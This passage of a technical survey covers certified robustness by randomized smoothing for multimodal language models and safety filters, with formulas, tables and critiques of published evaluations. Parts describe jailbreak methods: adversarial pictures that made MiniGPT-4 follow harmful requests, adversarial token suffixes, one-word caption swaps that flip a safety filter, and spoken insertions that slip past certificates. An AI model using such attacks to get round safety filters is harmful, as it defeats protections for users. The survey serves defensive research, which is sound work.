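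The experiments used LLaVA 1.6 as the model and Gemma 2, an open language model from Google with nine billion parameters, as the harmful-or-harmless judge. The 40 harmful prompts came from earlier research by Qi and co-authors, including a request for step-by-step instructions for a cryptocurrency scam. In that research, an attacker alters a picture, which can be unrelated to the request, to make the model comply.

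To compute a certificate, Seferis and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, added noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to the picture, and counted the judge's verdicts on the replies. If most verdicts are "harmless", the certificate gives a radius within which no change to the picture can reverse that majority. The proof doesn't cover changes to the text, an example of the single-modality limit that Delattre and colleagues criticise in existing smoothing guarantees.

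Some prompts had no certificate because the model already wrote mostly harmful replies to noisy images. Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave harmless replies more consistently than LLaVA, which Seferis and colleagues attribute to stronger safety training.

The judge received only the reply, so it could not tell whether "Yes, that's the right amount" was harmless advice about flour or dangerous advice about medicine. Even if the judge also receives the request, the certificate covers only the verdict, so an assistant that writes nonsense whenever the picture is noisy would score very well.

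Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed system returns a class instead of the original model's reply. If the system showed the user a reply to the clean picture, the certificate would not cover that reply. Showing a random reply from the noisy copies isn't safe either. If 99% of verdicts are "harmless" at the original picture, a change of size σ can raise the share of harmful verdicts from 1% to 9%, although the majority remains harmless. A safer system would show a reply only if the judge has found both that reply and the majority of replies harmless.

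### How much a smaller sample costs

Running a language model 10,000 times for one answer is rarely practical, so Seferis and colleagues derived a rule for how the average radius grows with the number of copies $n$. Relative to an unlimited sample, the radius is approximately

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z$ depends on the failure probability and is 3.29 for $\alpha = 0.001$. In the experiments, 100 copies gave roughly 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about 50% of the radius from 10,000.

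These percentages are close to what the sampling ceiling alone predicts when all the verdicts agree.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 | Share of the 10,000-copy ceiling | Share predicted by the rule | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 35% | 25% | about 1.6 s |
| 100 | 0.75 | 47% | 49% | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 77% | 88% | about 38 s |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 100% | 100% | – |

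The ceiling for 100 copies is 61% of the ceiling for 1,000 and 47% of the ceiling for 10,000. With 100 copies, an input on which 90% of the verdicts agreed would keep more, about 60% of its 10,000-copy radius. The reported drops therefore fit a model that gives harmless replies almost every time, and the number of copies explains most of the difference between the radii.

The ceiling also explains why Seferis and colleagues found radii above their prediction for small samples. Their rule treats the factor as nearly constant at 1.64 once the winning share exceeds 70%, but under their normal approximation the factor is about 2.5 at 70%, 1.3 at 90% and 3.0 at 99.9%. The normal approximation breaks down with very few copies. The rule is a reasonable guide to averages, but a defender should compute the exact limit for each input.

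The timings come from four data-centre GPUs, which could process about 50 noisy pictures at once in roughly the time needed for one, so a certificate from 100 copies is fast enough for some live uses. On average, 80 to 100 copies gave certified accuracy only about 10% lower than 1,000 copies did. But at $\sigma = 0.5$, no certificate from 100 copies can exceed a radius of 0.75, which is far smaller than the changes image jailbreaks usually make.

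### When the judge is wrong

A judge makes mistakes, so the share of "harmless" verdicts differs from the share of replies that really are harmless. Seferis and colleagues try to correct for this. Let $p$ be the true harmless share, $q$ the share of harmless verdicts and $\epsilon$ the judge's error rate. Their first theorem assumes that the judge mistakes harmful text for harmless exactly as often as the reverse, which gives

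$$q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\,\epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

If $q$ is above one half, this value of $p$ is at least $q$. The paper's second theorem shows that a defender who doesn't know $\epsilon$ can use $q$, as long as the judge errs less than half the time.

The conclusion fails when the errors are not symmetric. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of harmful replies that the judge calls harmless, and let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless replies that it calls harmful. Then

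$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,m.$$

According to the second theorem, if 90% of the verdicts are "harmless" and there is no sampling error, at least 90% of the replies are harmless for a radius of 0.64 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Judge's errors | True harmless share | True radius from that share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in each direction | 94.4% | 0.80 |
| 5% false alarms, no misses | 94.7% | 0.81 |
| 5% misses, no false alarms | 89.5% | 0.63 |
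| 40% misses, no false alarms | 83.3% | 0.48 |

A judge whose only errors are calling harmful text harmless makes the claimed radius too large. The overstatement is small at a 5% miss rate, but a certificate has to be valid every time. If the theorem's error rate means the share of all verdicts that are wrong, the overstatement can be much larger. When 60% of replies are harmless, a judge that always answers "harmless" is wrong 40% of the time. With 10,000 copies, the method would claim a radius of $3.20\sigma$, while the true harmless share supports only $0.25\sigma$.

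Treating the model and the judge as a single base model that takes a picture and returns a verdict removes the problem. The smoothing theorem then proves that the majority verdict stays the same for every change to the picture within the radius, regardless of the judge's accuracy. It doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

A defender who wants a statement about the replies themselves needs an upper limit on the miss rate. False alarms only lower $q$, so they can't make the following bound too optimistic:

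$$p \;\ge\; \frac{q-m}{1-m}.$$

With $q = 0.90$ and $m = 0.05$, the bound is 89.5%, which is exact for the third judge in the table. In practice, $q$ must be a lower confidence limit, and the miss rate must hold for the replies the system actually produces. Developers can measure an average miss rate on a test collection, but an attacker who alters the picture may steer the model towards wording that this judge tends to miss. The certificate for the combined system would still be valid, but the verdict it protects may be wrong.

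Grouping replies by meaning also makes the groups depend on which reply comes first, because Seferis and colleagues' algorithm compares each new reply with those it has already stored. Suppose the judge considers "about ten birds" equivalent to "about eleven", and "about eleven" equivalent to "about twelve", but not "about ten" to "about twelve". If "about eleven" comes first, all three replies form one group. If "about ten" comes first, "about twelve" starts a second group. Two runs on the same picture could therefore return different answers with different radii.

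Fixing a reference reply from a separate first sample makes the count valid, because the defender can then ask the judge whether each fresh reply is equivalent to that reference. Within the certified radius, most replies still match it. On an altered picture, however, the system may choose a different reference. More than half of the replies match each reference, so at least one reply matches both, but the two references may not match each other, just as "ten" and "twelve" don't. For distances, Kumar and Goldstein's triangle inequality limits the gap between the references, but a yes-or-no judge provides no such limit.

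### Audio language models

*SmoothGuard* (2025) is a defence for multimodal language models that can add noise to either images or audio. It generates several replies from noisy inputs, converts the replies to vectors, groups similar vectors and returns an answer from the largest group. The published tests use benchmarks with images and show improved resistance to attacks, but SmoothGuard does not provide a certified radius.

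Its vote would need changes before it could support a certificate. The boundaries between clusters depend on all the replies in the batch, so a reply has no fixed class. Even with fixed classes, small batches would give tiny radii. Ten unanimous replies would certify a radius of only $0.003\sigma$ at $\alpha = 0.001$.

No one appears to have published a certificate for the written answers of a large audio language model. The published certificates for sound cover classifiers and speaker identification, Olivier and Raj's construction for speech recognition is infeasible, and the certificates for judged answers use pictures as input. The smoothing theorem would allow a certificate for judged answers about audio. A defender could add noise to many copies of a waveform, ask an audio language model which bird is singing in each, have a judge extract the species from each answer, and count the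 votes.

Suppose the noise added to the three-second bird recording is 20 dB below the recording, and the model names the same species for all 1,000 noisy copies. The certificate would then cover every change at least 59 dB below the recording. If an audio model ran as fast as LLaVA did on the same hardware, the certificate would take less than a minute to compute, so running time doesn't explain the absence of such an experiment.

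Whether the votes would agree depends on how well the model recognizes speech through the noise. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) adds controlled corruption to clean speech and finds the level at which an audio language model's transcription becomes unreliable. Even for a single type of corruption, no one SNR separates reliable from unreliable transcripts for all recordings. The same σ may therefore leave some requests clear and make others unintelligible.

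Choosing σ separately for each recording breaks the standard smoothing proof, which compares the original and altered recordings under the same noise. If the system chooses σ from the recording it receives, an attacker may be able to change σ by altering the sound. A defender can safely use a fixed σ and let the system abstain on recordings that the noise makes unintelligible. The paper's reliability predictor, which takes its input from the model's frozen audio encoder, could serve this purpose if it ran on every noisy copy and "unreliable" counted as one of the classes.

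## Certifying text together with an image or a sound

A user can send a recording with a typed question, or a picture with a caption, and an attacker can change both at once. The certificates for multimodal models described so far assume that only one input changes. Certifying the text as well requires a different kind of noise, because words are discrete and can't be shifted by a small numerical amount.

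### Noise for words

Two kinds of token noise are common. Masking hides each token behind a blank marker with probability $\beta$. Uniform replacement swaps each token, with probability $\beta$, for a different token chosen at random from the vocabulary. The defender runs the model on many noisy copies and counts how often it gives a particular answer. The attacker may change up to $d$ tokens.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, adapt the worst-case argument for Gaussian noise to tokens. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the noise turns the text $x$ into $z$, and let $x'$ be the attacked text. They again rank noisy texts by the ratio $p(z \mid x')/p(z \mid x)$, but with token noise this ratio takes only a few values, so large groups of noisy texts tie.

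Chen and colleagues treat the calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy text $z$ is an item with weight $p(z \mid x)$ and value $p(z \mid x')$. The goal is to choose items whose total weight is exactly $p$, the answer's share of the votes, while keeping their total value as low as possible. Items can be split, so the best method is to take those with the lowest value per unit of weight first and split the last one to fit. The resulting total value is the smallest share of the votes that the answer can have after the attack.

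Suppose the vocabulary has four words and $\beta = 0.3$, so each wrong word appears with probability 0.1. The attacker changes "lock" to "unlock" and nothing else. The unchanged words have the same noise in both sentences, so they cancel in the ratio.

| Noisy word | Weight (original was "lock") | Cost (original was "unlock") | Cost per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| lock | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
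| either of the other two words | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| unlock | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

If 95% of the noisy copies produce the answer, the knapsack holds all of the first two rows and half of the third. The total is $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.65$, so the answer keeps its majority. If only 90% produce it, the total is 0.3 and the answer may lose its majority.

With a realistic vocabulary, the third row almost disappears. For 50,257 tokens it weighs about 0.000006, so it matters only if the defender can prove a vote share above 99.9994%. Below that level, replacement gives practically the same guarantee as masking, which has a simple formula. A masked copy carries no trace of the attack if the mask covers all $d$ changed tokens, which happens with probability $\beta^d$. Every other copy might get a different answer, so the share after the attack is at least

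$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

Chen and colleagues prove that replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking for the same $p$ and for $\beta$ up to $1 - 1/|\mathcal V|$, where $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. They also prove that the two radii converge as the vocabulary grows. In practice $p$ may differ between the two methods, because masked text may be easier for a model to interpret than text containing random words.

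Even a unanimous vote guarantees only $\beta^d$, so a majority-vote certificate for one changed token requires masking more than half of the text. With lighter masking, certifying anything requires a decision threshold well below one half.

### Certified safety detectors

Chen and colleagues do this for safety detectors, which they build by instructing a language model to label requests as harmful or harmless. Their smoothed detector flags a request when its score, the average verdict over the noisy copies, is at least $\tau = 0.000046$. They tested it on 50 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection, with a million noisy copies of each.

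When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere and $\beta$ was 0.1, the average certified radius under uniform replacement was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o and 1.54 for one based on Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. In a second test, the attacker could change only the end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens fixed, appended padding, and added noise to everything after the tenth token, including the rest of the request, because a defender can't tell where an attacker's suffix begins.

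The certified radii in the suffix test are much larger, but most of the increase comes from the noise level. A certificate requires $\beta^d$ to exceed $\tau$ by enough to allow for sampling error. The second column gives the largest $d$ that meets this condition with a million unanimous votes at 99% confidence.

| β | Largest possible radius | Average with masking | Average with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
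| 0.1 | 4 tokens | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 7 tokens | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| 0.5 | 14 tokens | 12.35 | 11.47 |

The average radii are close to the maximum, as were the median radii for keyword recordings. They depend mainly on $\beta$ and $\tau$, and a better detector could hardly increase them. Chen and colleagues also report that raising $\tau$ to 0.1 or 0.5 reduces the average radius to zero in the test that allows changes anywhere. This would happen with any detector, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the bound can't exceed 0.1 for even one changed token.

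A large radius isn't always desirable. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens an attacker could change in each request, whichever tokens they chose, before the request might lose its harmful meaning, and the average was 2.12. A detector certified beyond that number must also flag some harmless texts.

They also attacked complete language models protected by token noise, using 20-token suffixes and full knowledge of the defence. The models refused 80% to 88% of the harmful requests, while the refusal rate fell to 0% for most of the deterministic defences in the same test. Chen and colleagues consider the high figures too optimistic, because random noise makes it hard for an attacker to find a good suffix even when one exists, so the true robustness to a 20-token suffix is unknown.

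### Does routing inside the model matter?

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that these proofs fail for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A changed word can change the choice of experts, and in the paper's view the certificate then describes a different function. On a sentiment test, attacks broke 33% to 39% of the certificates issued by two existing masking methods. CertMoE also checks that the router's choices stay within a fixed pool of experts, which reduced the broken certificates to between 0% and 12% but lowered the share of inputs with a certificate from 86–96% to 22–64%. The argument about routing is unconvincing, because the model and its router together are one fixed function from text to label, and the smoothing theorem requires nothing more. The certificates probably failed because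 they depend on an estimate instead of a proven bound. The experiments mask only 20% of the words, so a changed word remains visible in about 80% of the copies, and even a unanimous vote could fall to 20%. A sound bound would certify nothing here. The methods issue certificates because they multiply the possible loss of votes by a constant below 1, which they estimate from samples and do not bound. CertMoE estimates its constants in the same way, and its experiments include no model without a router for comparison.

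### Keeping a few pieces of each input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to several inputs at once. It divides each input into basic elements, such as pixels, video frames or audio frames. The attacker may add, delete or arbitrarily change up to $r_i$ elements of input $i$. For each vote, the defender randomly selects $k_i$ of the $n_i$ elements in each input $i$ and runs the model on only those.

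If the attacker changes elements without adding or deleting any, a random sample misses all the changed ones with probability

$$o = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

The model gives the same answer on these samples before and after the attack. In the worst case, all the other samples switch from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner's share is at least $p_A$ and the runner-up's is at most $p_B$, the result can't change as long as

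$$p_A - (1 - o) \;\ge\; p_B + (1 - o).$$

The full theorem adds small rounding terms and covers added and deleted elements with slightly different formulas.

A three-second video might have 300 audio frames and 90 picture frames. For each vote, the defender keeps a sample of 10 audio frames and 5 picture frames. If the attacker changes 5 audio frames and 2 picture frames, a sample misses the changed audio with probability 0.84 and the changed pictures with probability 0.89, so it misses both with probability 0.75. The winner then needs a lead of about 50 percentage points to be certified, so a vote of 80% to 20% is enough.

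This guarantee covers very different sounds than a Gaussian certificate does. A short bang changes only a few audio frames, so MMCert's guarantee covers it at any volume. A barely audible hiss over the whole recording changes all 300 frames, so MMCert gives no protection against it.

The definition of an audio frame also matters because spectrogram windows overlap, so one click affects two or three frames. In Whisper's front end, a loud click can even raise the minimum value assigned to every quiet spectrogram cell in the recording. A defender who wants a guarantee about the waveform should therefore cut the waveform into separate blocks and compute the spectrogram only from the blocks kept in the sample.

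Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on finding the road in pairs of colour and depth images, and on recognising emotions from video with sound. They report that it gave better guarantees on both tasks than randomized ablation, an earlier subsampling method for models with a single input. The emotion test appears to have produced one of the few published certificates that cover sound together with another input.

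### Why separate certificates don't combine

Delattre and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image and token noise to the text, and certify the joint decision. Their method, hybrid smoothing, is necessary because an attack on both inputs can succeed even when each input has its own valid certificate.

Suppose the model in the earlier example takes a picture along with the sentence about the lock, and 95% of the noisy text–picture pairs get the same answer. That answer keeps at least 65% of the vote if only the text changes, from "lock" to "unlock", and at least 74% if only the picture changes, by $\sigma$. Both certificates are correct, but if the attacker makes both changes, the answer's share can fall to 40%.

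The worst model for the joint attack can answer wrongly on pairs where the text and the picture each give only weak evidence of the attack. A certificate for the text or the picture alone doesn't account for such pairs. Delattre and colleagues prove that, in general, no combination of one rule for the text and another for the picture can describe this worst model.

The two certificates can validly be applied one after the other. The text attack leaves at least 65%, and the picture certificate can start from that figure instead of 95%. This gives a lower bound of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.65) - 1) \approx 0.27$, which is sound but loose, since the true worst case is 0.40.

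### The joint bound

For each noisy text $z$, let $\gamma(z) = p(z \mid x')/p(z \mid x)$ be its likelihood ratio. For a picture change of length $r$, define

$$F(t) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\right).$$

$F(t)$ is the probability that a noisy pair has a joint likelihood ratio of at most $t$. Token noise alone would make $F$ jump from one group of tied texts to the next. The picture noise breaks the ties, so $F$ rises smoothly and equals the vote share $p$ at exactly one value, $t^*$. The smallest share that the answer can have after the attack is

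$$V = \sum_z p(z \mid x')\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t^*}{\gamma(z)} - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, $r = \sigma$ gives $t^* \approx 4.7$ and $V \approx 0.40$. The sums have few terms in practice because texts with the same ratio can share a term. Delattre and colleagues also prove that $V$ never increases as $r$ grows, so a defender needs to check only the largest permitted change to the picture. Their algorithm has four steps.

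1. Run the model on noisy text–picture pairs and compute a lower confidence limit on the share that get the answer.
2. For a text budget of $d$ tokens, group the noisy texts by likelihood ratio. Both kinds of token noise treat all words alike, so every attack that changes $d$ tokens produces the same groups, and the defender doesn't have to search through attacks.
3. Find $t^*$ by repeatedly halving an interval, and round down so that numerical error can only make the guarantee smaller.
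4. Compute $V$ and find the largest $r$ for which it stays above the threshold $\tau$.

(A passage in the appendix states the last condition the wrong way round. The theorem has it right.)

With masking, the radius has a closed form:

$$R = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{\beta^d}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\beta^d}\right)\right].$$

For $d = 0$ this is the ordinary Gaussian radius with threshold $\tau$. There is no certificate if either $1 - p$ or $\tau$ is at least $\beta^d$. Delattre and colleagues use uniform replacement for suffix attacks because they consider its bounds stronger. The earlier calculation shows that the difference is negligible with tens of thousands of tokens and 10,000 votes, so the masking formula describes both methods. The table gives picture radii for $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, ignoring sampling error.

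| Changed tokens | 90% "unsafe", τ = 0.000046 | 99.9% "unsafe", τ = 0.000046 | 99.9% "unsafe", majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.2 | none |
| 2 | none | 5.3 | none |
| 3 | none | 4.3 | none |
| 4 | none | 2.9 | none |
| 5 | none | none | none |

The same theorem applies to any mixture of continuous and discrete inputs. Delattre and colleagues first tested it on census records, which contain numbers such as age and categories such as occupation. They certified over 30% of the records at a radius of 1.9 in the standardised numbers when no category was changed, but none beyond a radius of 0.75 when two categories were changed.

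### A filter for pictures with captions

The main test uses LLaVA-Guard, an open model that labels a text–picture pair as safe or unsafe according to a written policy. To find pairs that are harmful only in combination, Delattre and colleagues took memes from the Hateful Memes collection, erased the captions with an image editor, and supplied the text separately. They kept 400 pairs in which LLaVA-Guard labelled the text and the picture safe on their own but unsafe together. To get a pair labelled safe, the attacker could append tokens to the text and change the picture by a limited ℓ2 distance. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and, for the text, $\beta = 0.25$.

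| Method | Average picture radius | Average text budget |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 tokens |
| Hybrid smoothing | 3.76 | 3.07 tokens |

In their conference slides, Delattre and colleagues conclude that the joint certificate "loses little" compared with the separate ones. However, the two hybrid averages don't hold at the same time, because the picture radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker adds only one token. In a related experiment with $\sigma = 1$, the average picture radius at each pair's largest text budget was 3.21. The averages in the table cover only the 100 of 400 pairs for which at least one method produced a non-trivial certificate.

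Certified accuracy drops quickly as the suffix gets longer. With three added tokens and a picture change of 0.5, it was 38% for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 36% for $\sigma = 1$. From five tokens onwards, the certificates were nearly vacuous even without a picture change. The closed form explains this drop. At $\beta = 0.25$, certifying five added tokens requires a vote share above 99.9%, so at most 2 of the 10,000 copies can get a "safe" vote. Six can't be certified even with a unanimous vote, because 10,000 samples are too few to prove a high enough share.

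Strengthening the text noise by raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average text budget from 2.3 to 4.0 tokens but reduced the share of certified pairs from 82% to 59%. The percentages in this experiment are all multiples of 1/17, so it may have used as few as 17 pairs.

If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average text budget falls to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone, so the hybrid method usually can't certify even one changed token. Delattre and colleagues point out that changing "love" to "hate" in the meme caption "Look how many people love you" can flip the decision.

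The suffix results also require the system to locate the end of the original text, because the noise affects only the appended tokens. A filter that receives a text with the attacker's suffix already attached has no obvious way to find that point. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to everything after the tenth token. Delattre and colleagues' guarantee therefore suits a system that marks the boundary, for example by placing untrusted text after a fixed template. At $\beta = 0.25$, adding noise to the whole text reduced the filter's accuracy to about a third, while adding it to the suffix alone left accuracy above 90%.

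The method was also tested on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 1,680 text–picture pairs. Just 7.5% of the pairs were harmful only when the text and picture were combined. For those pairs, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average picture radius was 3.37.

A full hybrid certificate took about 500 seconds on a data-centre GPU, compared with 156 seconds for a certificate that uses noise on the picture alone, because the hybrid procedure covers several text budgets. The mathematics takes less than a second, and the rest of the time is spent running LLaVA-Guard. A faster version took 44 seconds but reduced the average picture radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

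### Attacks and subsampling on the same filter

Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 pairs by alternately altering the text and the picture to increase the share of "safe" votes. Each attack ran for 20 rounds. The attacks in the first row stay within the certified budgets, and those in the other rows exceed one of them.

| Added tokens | Picture change | "Safe" after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| certified budget | certified radius | 74% |
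| certified budget | 1.5 times the radius | 75% |
| certified budget | 3 times the radius | 77% |
| 2 more | certified radius | 76% |
| 4 more | certified radius | 90% |

The last column is probably the average share of "safe" votes. The paper defines it as the share of trials in which the probability of "safe" crossed the decision threshold, but that would mean most of the certificates failed. The discussion instead compares the percentages with 99.995%, the level at which the filter would stop flagging, and concludes that none failed.

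On that reading, the attacks would have beaten an ordinary majority vote in a typical case while staying within the certified budgets. The certificates hold only because the threshold is so low. The test also couldn't have confirmed a failure, since it estimated each share from 1,000 copies. Even 1,000 "safe" votes out of 1,000 are compatible with an "unsafe" share of 0.46%, which is 100 times the threshold. The attacks do suggest that the text is the weaker side, because four more tokens helped the attacker far more than tripling the change to the picture.

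Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert-style subsampling on about 100 of these pairs. The average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100% to 12% when they kept half of the words and half of the picture patches, and to 1.8% when they kept a twentieth. They report that no pair stayed above the threshold in either case. A pair can be harmful because of one word and one detail in the picture, and a random sample often misses at least one of them.

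The result of zero can't refer to the threshold of 0.000046, however, because the average couldn't be 12% if every pair were below that value. The subsampling method's threshold must have been much higher than the hybrid method's, so the comparison isn't fair. A lower threshold might not have helped much, because one changed word appears in half of the samples when the defender keeps half of the words. A certificate then needs an "unsafe" share above 50%, far more than the 12% average.

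### A decision threshold of 0.000046

For changes to the picture alone, a threshold of 0.000046 adds $3.91\sigma$ to the radius that a majority vote would certify. The average radius of 3.99 for picture noise must come from the experiments with $\sigma = 1$, because 10,000 votes at $\sigma = 0.5$ can't certify a radius above 3.61. A radius of 3.99 at $\sigma = 1$ corresponds to an "unsafe" share of only 53%, which would give a radius of 0.08 under a majority vote.

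Delattre and colleagues argue that certification at such a low threshold requires a filter that is highly confident in its "unsafe" label, but this is true only for changes to the text. Certifying against even one added token requires more than 75% "unsafe" votes at $\beta = 0.25$. For changes to the picture, four "unsafe" votes out of 10,000 copies are enough to certify the label at radius zero with 99% confidence.

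The same rule applies to harmless inputs. If LLaVA-Guard wrongly labels one in 1,000 noisy copies of a holiday photo "unsafe", the smoothed filter flags the photo and, at $\sigma = 1$, certifies that wrong label within a radius of about 0.8. The filter would let the photo through only if LLaVA-Guard made this mistake on fewer than one copy in 21,700.

Little evidence has been published on harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing their own detectors on harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions for chatbots. They warn that this calibration does not independently estimate how often the detector would flag harmless requests in general. The value 0.000046 equals the 99% upper limit on an error rate after no errors in 100,000 trials, so they may have calculated it that way.

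Delattre and colleagues reused the same number for a different filter, different data and noise added to pictures. They checked that noise in the picture alone doesn't cause "unsafe" verdicts, but they don't report how often the smoothed filter flags harmless pairs. That rate can't be worked out from their accuracy figures either. Accuracy is 100% before any noise is added, so the test set probably contains only pairs that the filter already flags.

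A low threshold also makes the filter slow, because a deployed filter has to estimate its score from a sample. Near the edge of the certified region, an attacker may reduce the "unsafe" share to just above 0.000046. With 10,000 copies, the filter would then get no "unsafe" votes 63% of the time and would let the attack through. To get at least one such vote with 99% probability, it would need 100,000 copies, which would take about 26 minutes per request at the speed of the picture experiments.

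### Sound in place of the picture

The joint theorem requires only Gaussian noise on a list of numbers, so it applies to a waveform as well as an image. The text noise, algorithm and formulas stay the same. For audio, the filter would have to judge typed text and a recording together, for example when a user types a request to explain or continue what someone says in the recording.

Suppose the recording lasts three seconds, the noise is 20 dB below it, and the filter classifies 99.9% of the noisy copies as unsafe. Converting the earlier table's radii for 99.9% to decibels gives the following guarantees.

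| Added tokens | Threshold | Changes to the sound covered by the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | majority vote | at least 57 dB below the recording |
| 0 | 0.000046 | at least 50 dB below |
| 1 | 0.000046 | at least 51 dB below |
| 3 | 0.000046 | at least 54 dB below |
| 5 | 0.000046 | none |

The low threshold improves the guarantee for sound by only 7 dB, a small gain given the extra false alarms. It matters much more for text, because a majority vote can't certify even one added token at this noise level.

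Pictures and sound can also share one certificate. If the picture and sound have noise levels $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and changes of length $r_1$ and $r_2$, the defender can divide each input by its noise level and treat the results as a single list. The quantity $r/\sigma$ in the theorem then becomes $\sqrt{(r_1/\sigma_1)^2 + (r_2/\sigma_2)^2}$. If the sound change alone reaches the certified limit, the certificate allows no change to the picture.

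Speech recordings contain words, which creates a problem that pictures mostly avoid. An attacker can add a spoken sentence to the recording as easily as a typed one to the text. The added speech is far louder than the changes the certificate covers, and the text budget doesn't cover it because it isn't typed. Transcribing the recording and treating the transcript as the text input wouldn't solve this, because the theorem assumes separate limits on changes to the two inputs, and one change to a waveform could alter any number of words in its transcript. Subsampling blocks of sound could cover a short spoken insertion, but it would probably fail when the harmful meaning depends on one or two words.

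No one appears to have published a hybrid certificate for text and sound. Delattre and colleagues tested images paired with text, and numerical data paired with categorical data. Wang and colleagues tested sound with video, but counted the changed frames instead of measuring how large the changes were. Testing a text-and-sound certificate would require an audio safety filter that still works in noise, and a set of harmless recordings to measure its false alarms.

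## When a valid certificate says too little

A certificate can be sound, cover an accurate model and still leave a system open to attack. The certified radius may be much smaller than the changes attackers make. Attackers may also change something the threat model ignores, such as the speaker's voice. Finally, the deployed system may differ from the one in the proof.

### Grey levels and jailbreak pictures

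Most published attacks on pictures limit how far each value may move, rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change. If every value may change, an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees robustness only to changes of up to $R/\sqrt{d}$ per value, where $d$ is the number of values. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388. At σ = 0.5, the noise level that Seferis and colleagues used for judged answers, 10,000 unanimous verdicts certify a radius of 1.6, which is 0.0041 per value, or just over one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

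Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) made much larger changes in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They altered a picture of a panda until the open model MiniGPT-4 became likely to write 66 hateful sentences. They then gave the model this picture with 40 harmful requests, which Seferis and colleagues later reused. They sampled ten replies to each request and checked by hand whether the model had complied.

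| Largest change per value | Largest ℓ2 size | Hate speech | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 26% | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| 16 grey levels | 24 | 62% | 59% | 80% | 50% |
| 32 grey levels | 49 | 70% | 74% | 87% | 73% |
| 64 grey levels | 97 | 78% | 84% | 81% | 53% |
| no limit | – | 79% | 91% | 84% | 63% |

Even at 16 grey levels, the change can be 15 times the certified radius. Certifying a change of that size with 10,000 unanimous votes would require σ = 7.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. These figures don't show how small a successful attack can be, because the table has no budget below 16 grey levels. In three of the four categories, 16 grey levels already produced more than half of the largest increase.

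Qi and colleagues also point out that a jailbreak picture doesn't have to look normal. Someone who wants forbidden instructions supplies the picture and doesn't mind if it looks strange. The attack in the last row of the table started from random noise, so there was no original picture to measure a distance from.

Small, hidden changes matter more when someone other than the attacker supplies the input. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who posts a slightly altered picture online for others to download and feed to an image generator. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures, the attack made the generator produce a tiger 23% of the time with changes of one grey level, 76% with four and 93% with eight. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tests captions and answers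 to questions about pictures with changes of four and eight grey levels. A guarantee against changes of one grey level is therefore relevant to the smallest hidden attacks, and the best smoothed ImageNet classifiers provide it for roughly 40% of pictures.

Noise appears to protect against much larger changes than a proof can confirm. Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture once and removes it with a diffusion model. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, 34.8% of the outputs were toxic with the unaltered panda image, and the attack at 16 grey levels raised this to 53.6%. DiffPure at a medium noise level lowered it to 37.5%. This result covers only the attack they ran, and they warn that one adapted to the defence might do better.

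### Other kinds of noise

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it spreads equally in all directions. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might work equally well for other norms. In 2020, three papers showed that no distribution works as well for ℓ∞, at least if the proof uses only votes.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, asked how much noise such a guarantee needs. Suppose that whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than a share $m$ of the votes, no change of up to $r$ per value can alter the result. Suppose also that this holds for every possible base model. Then the variance of the noise, averaged over the $d$ values, is at least

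$$\frac{r^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-m}{m^2}.$$

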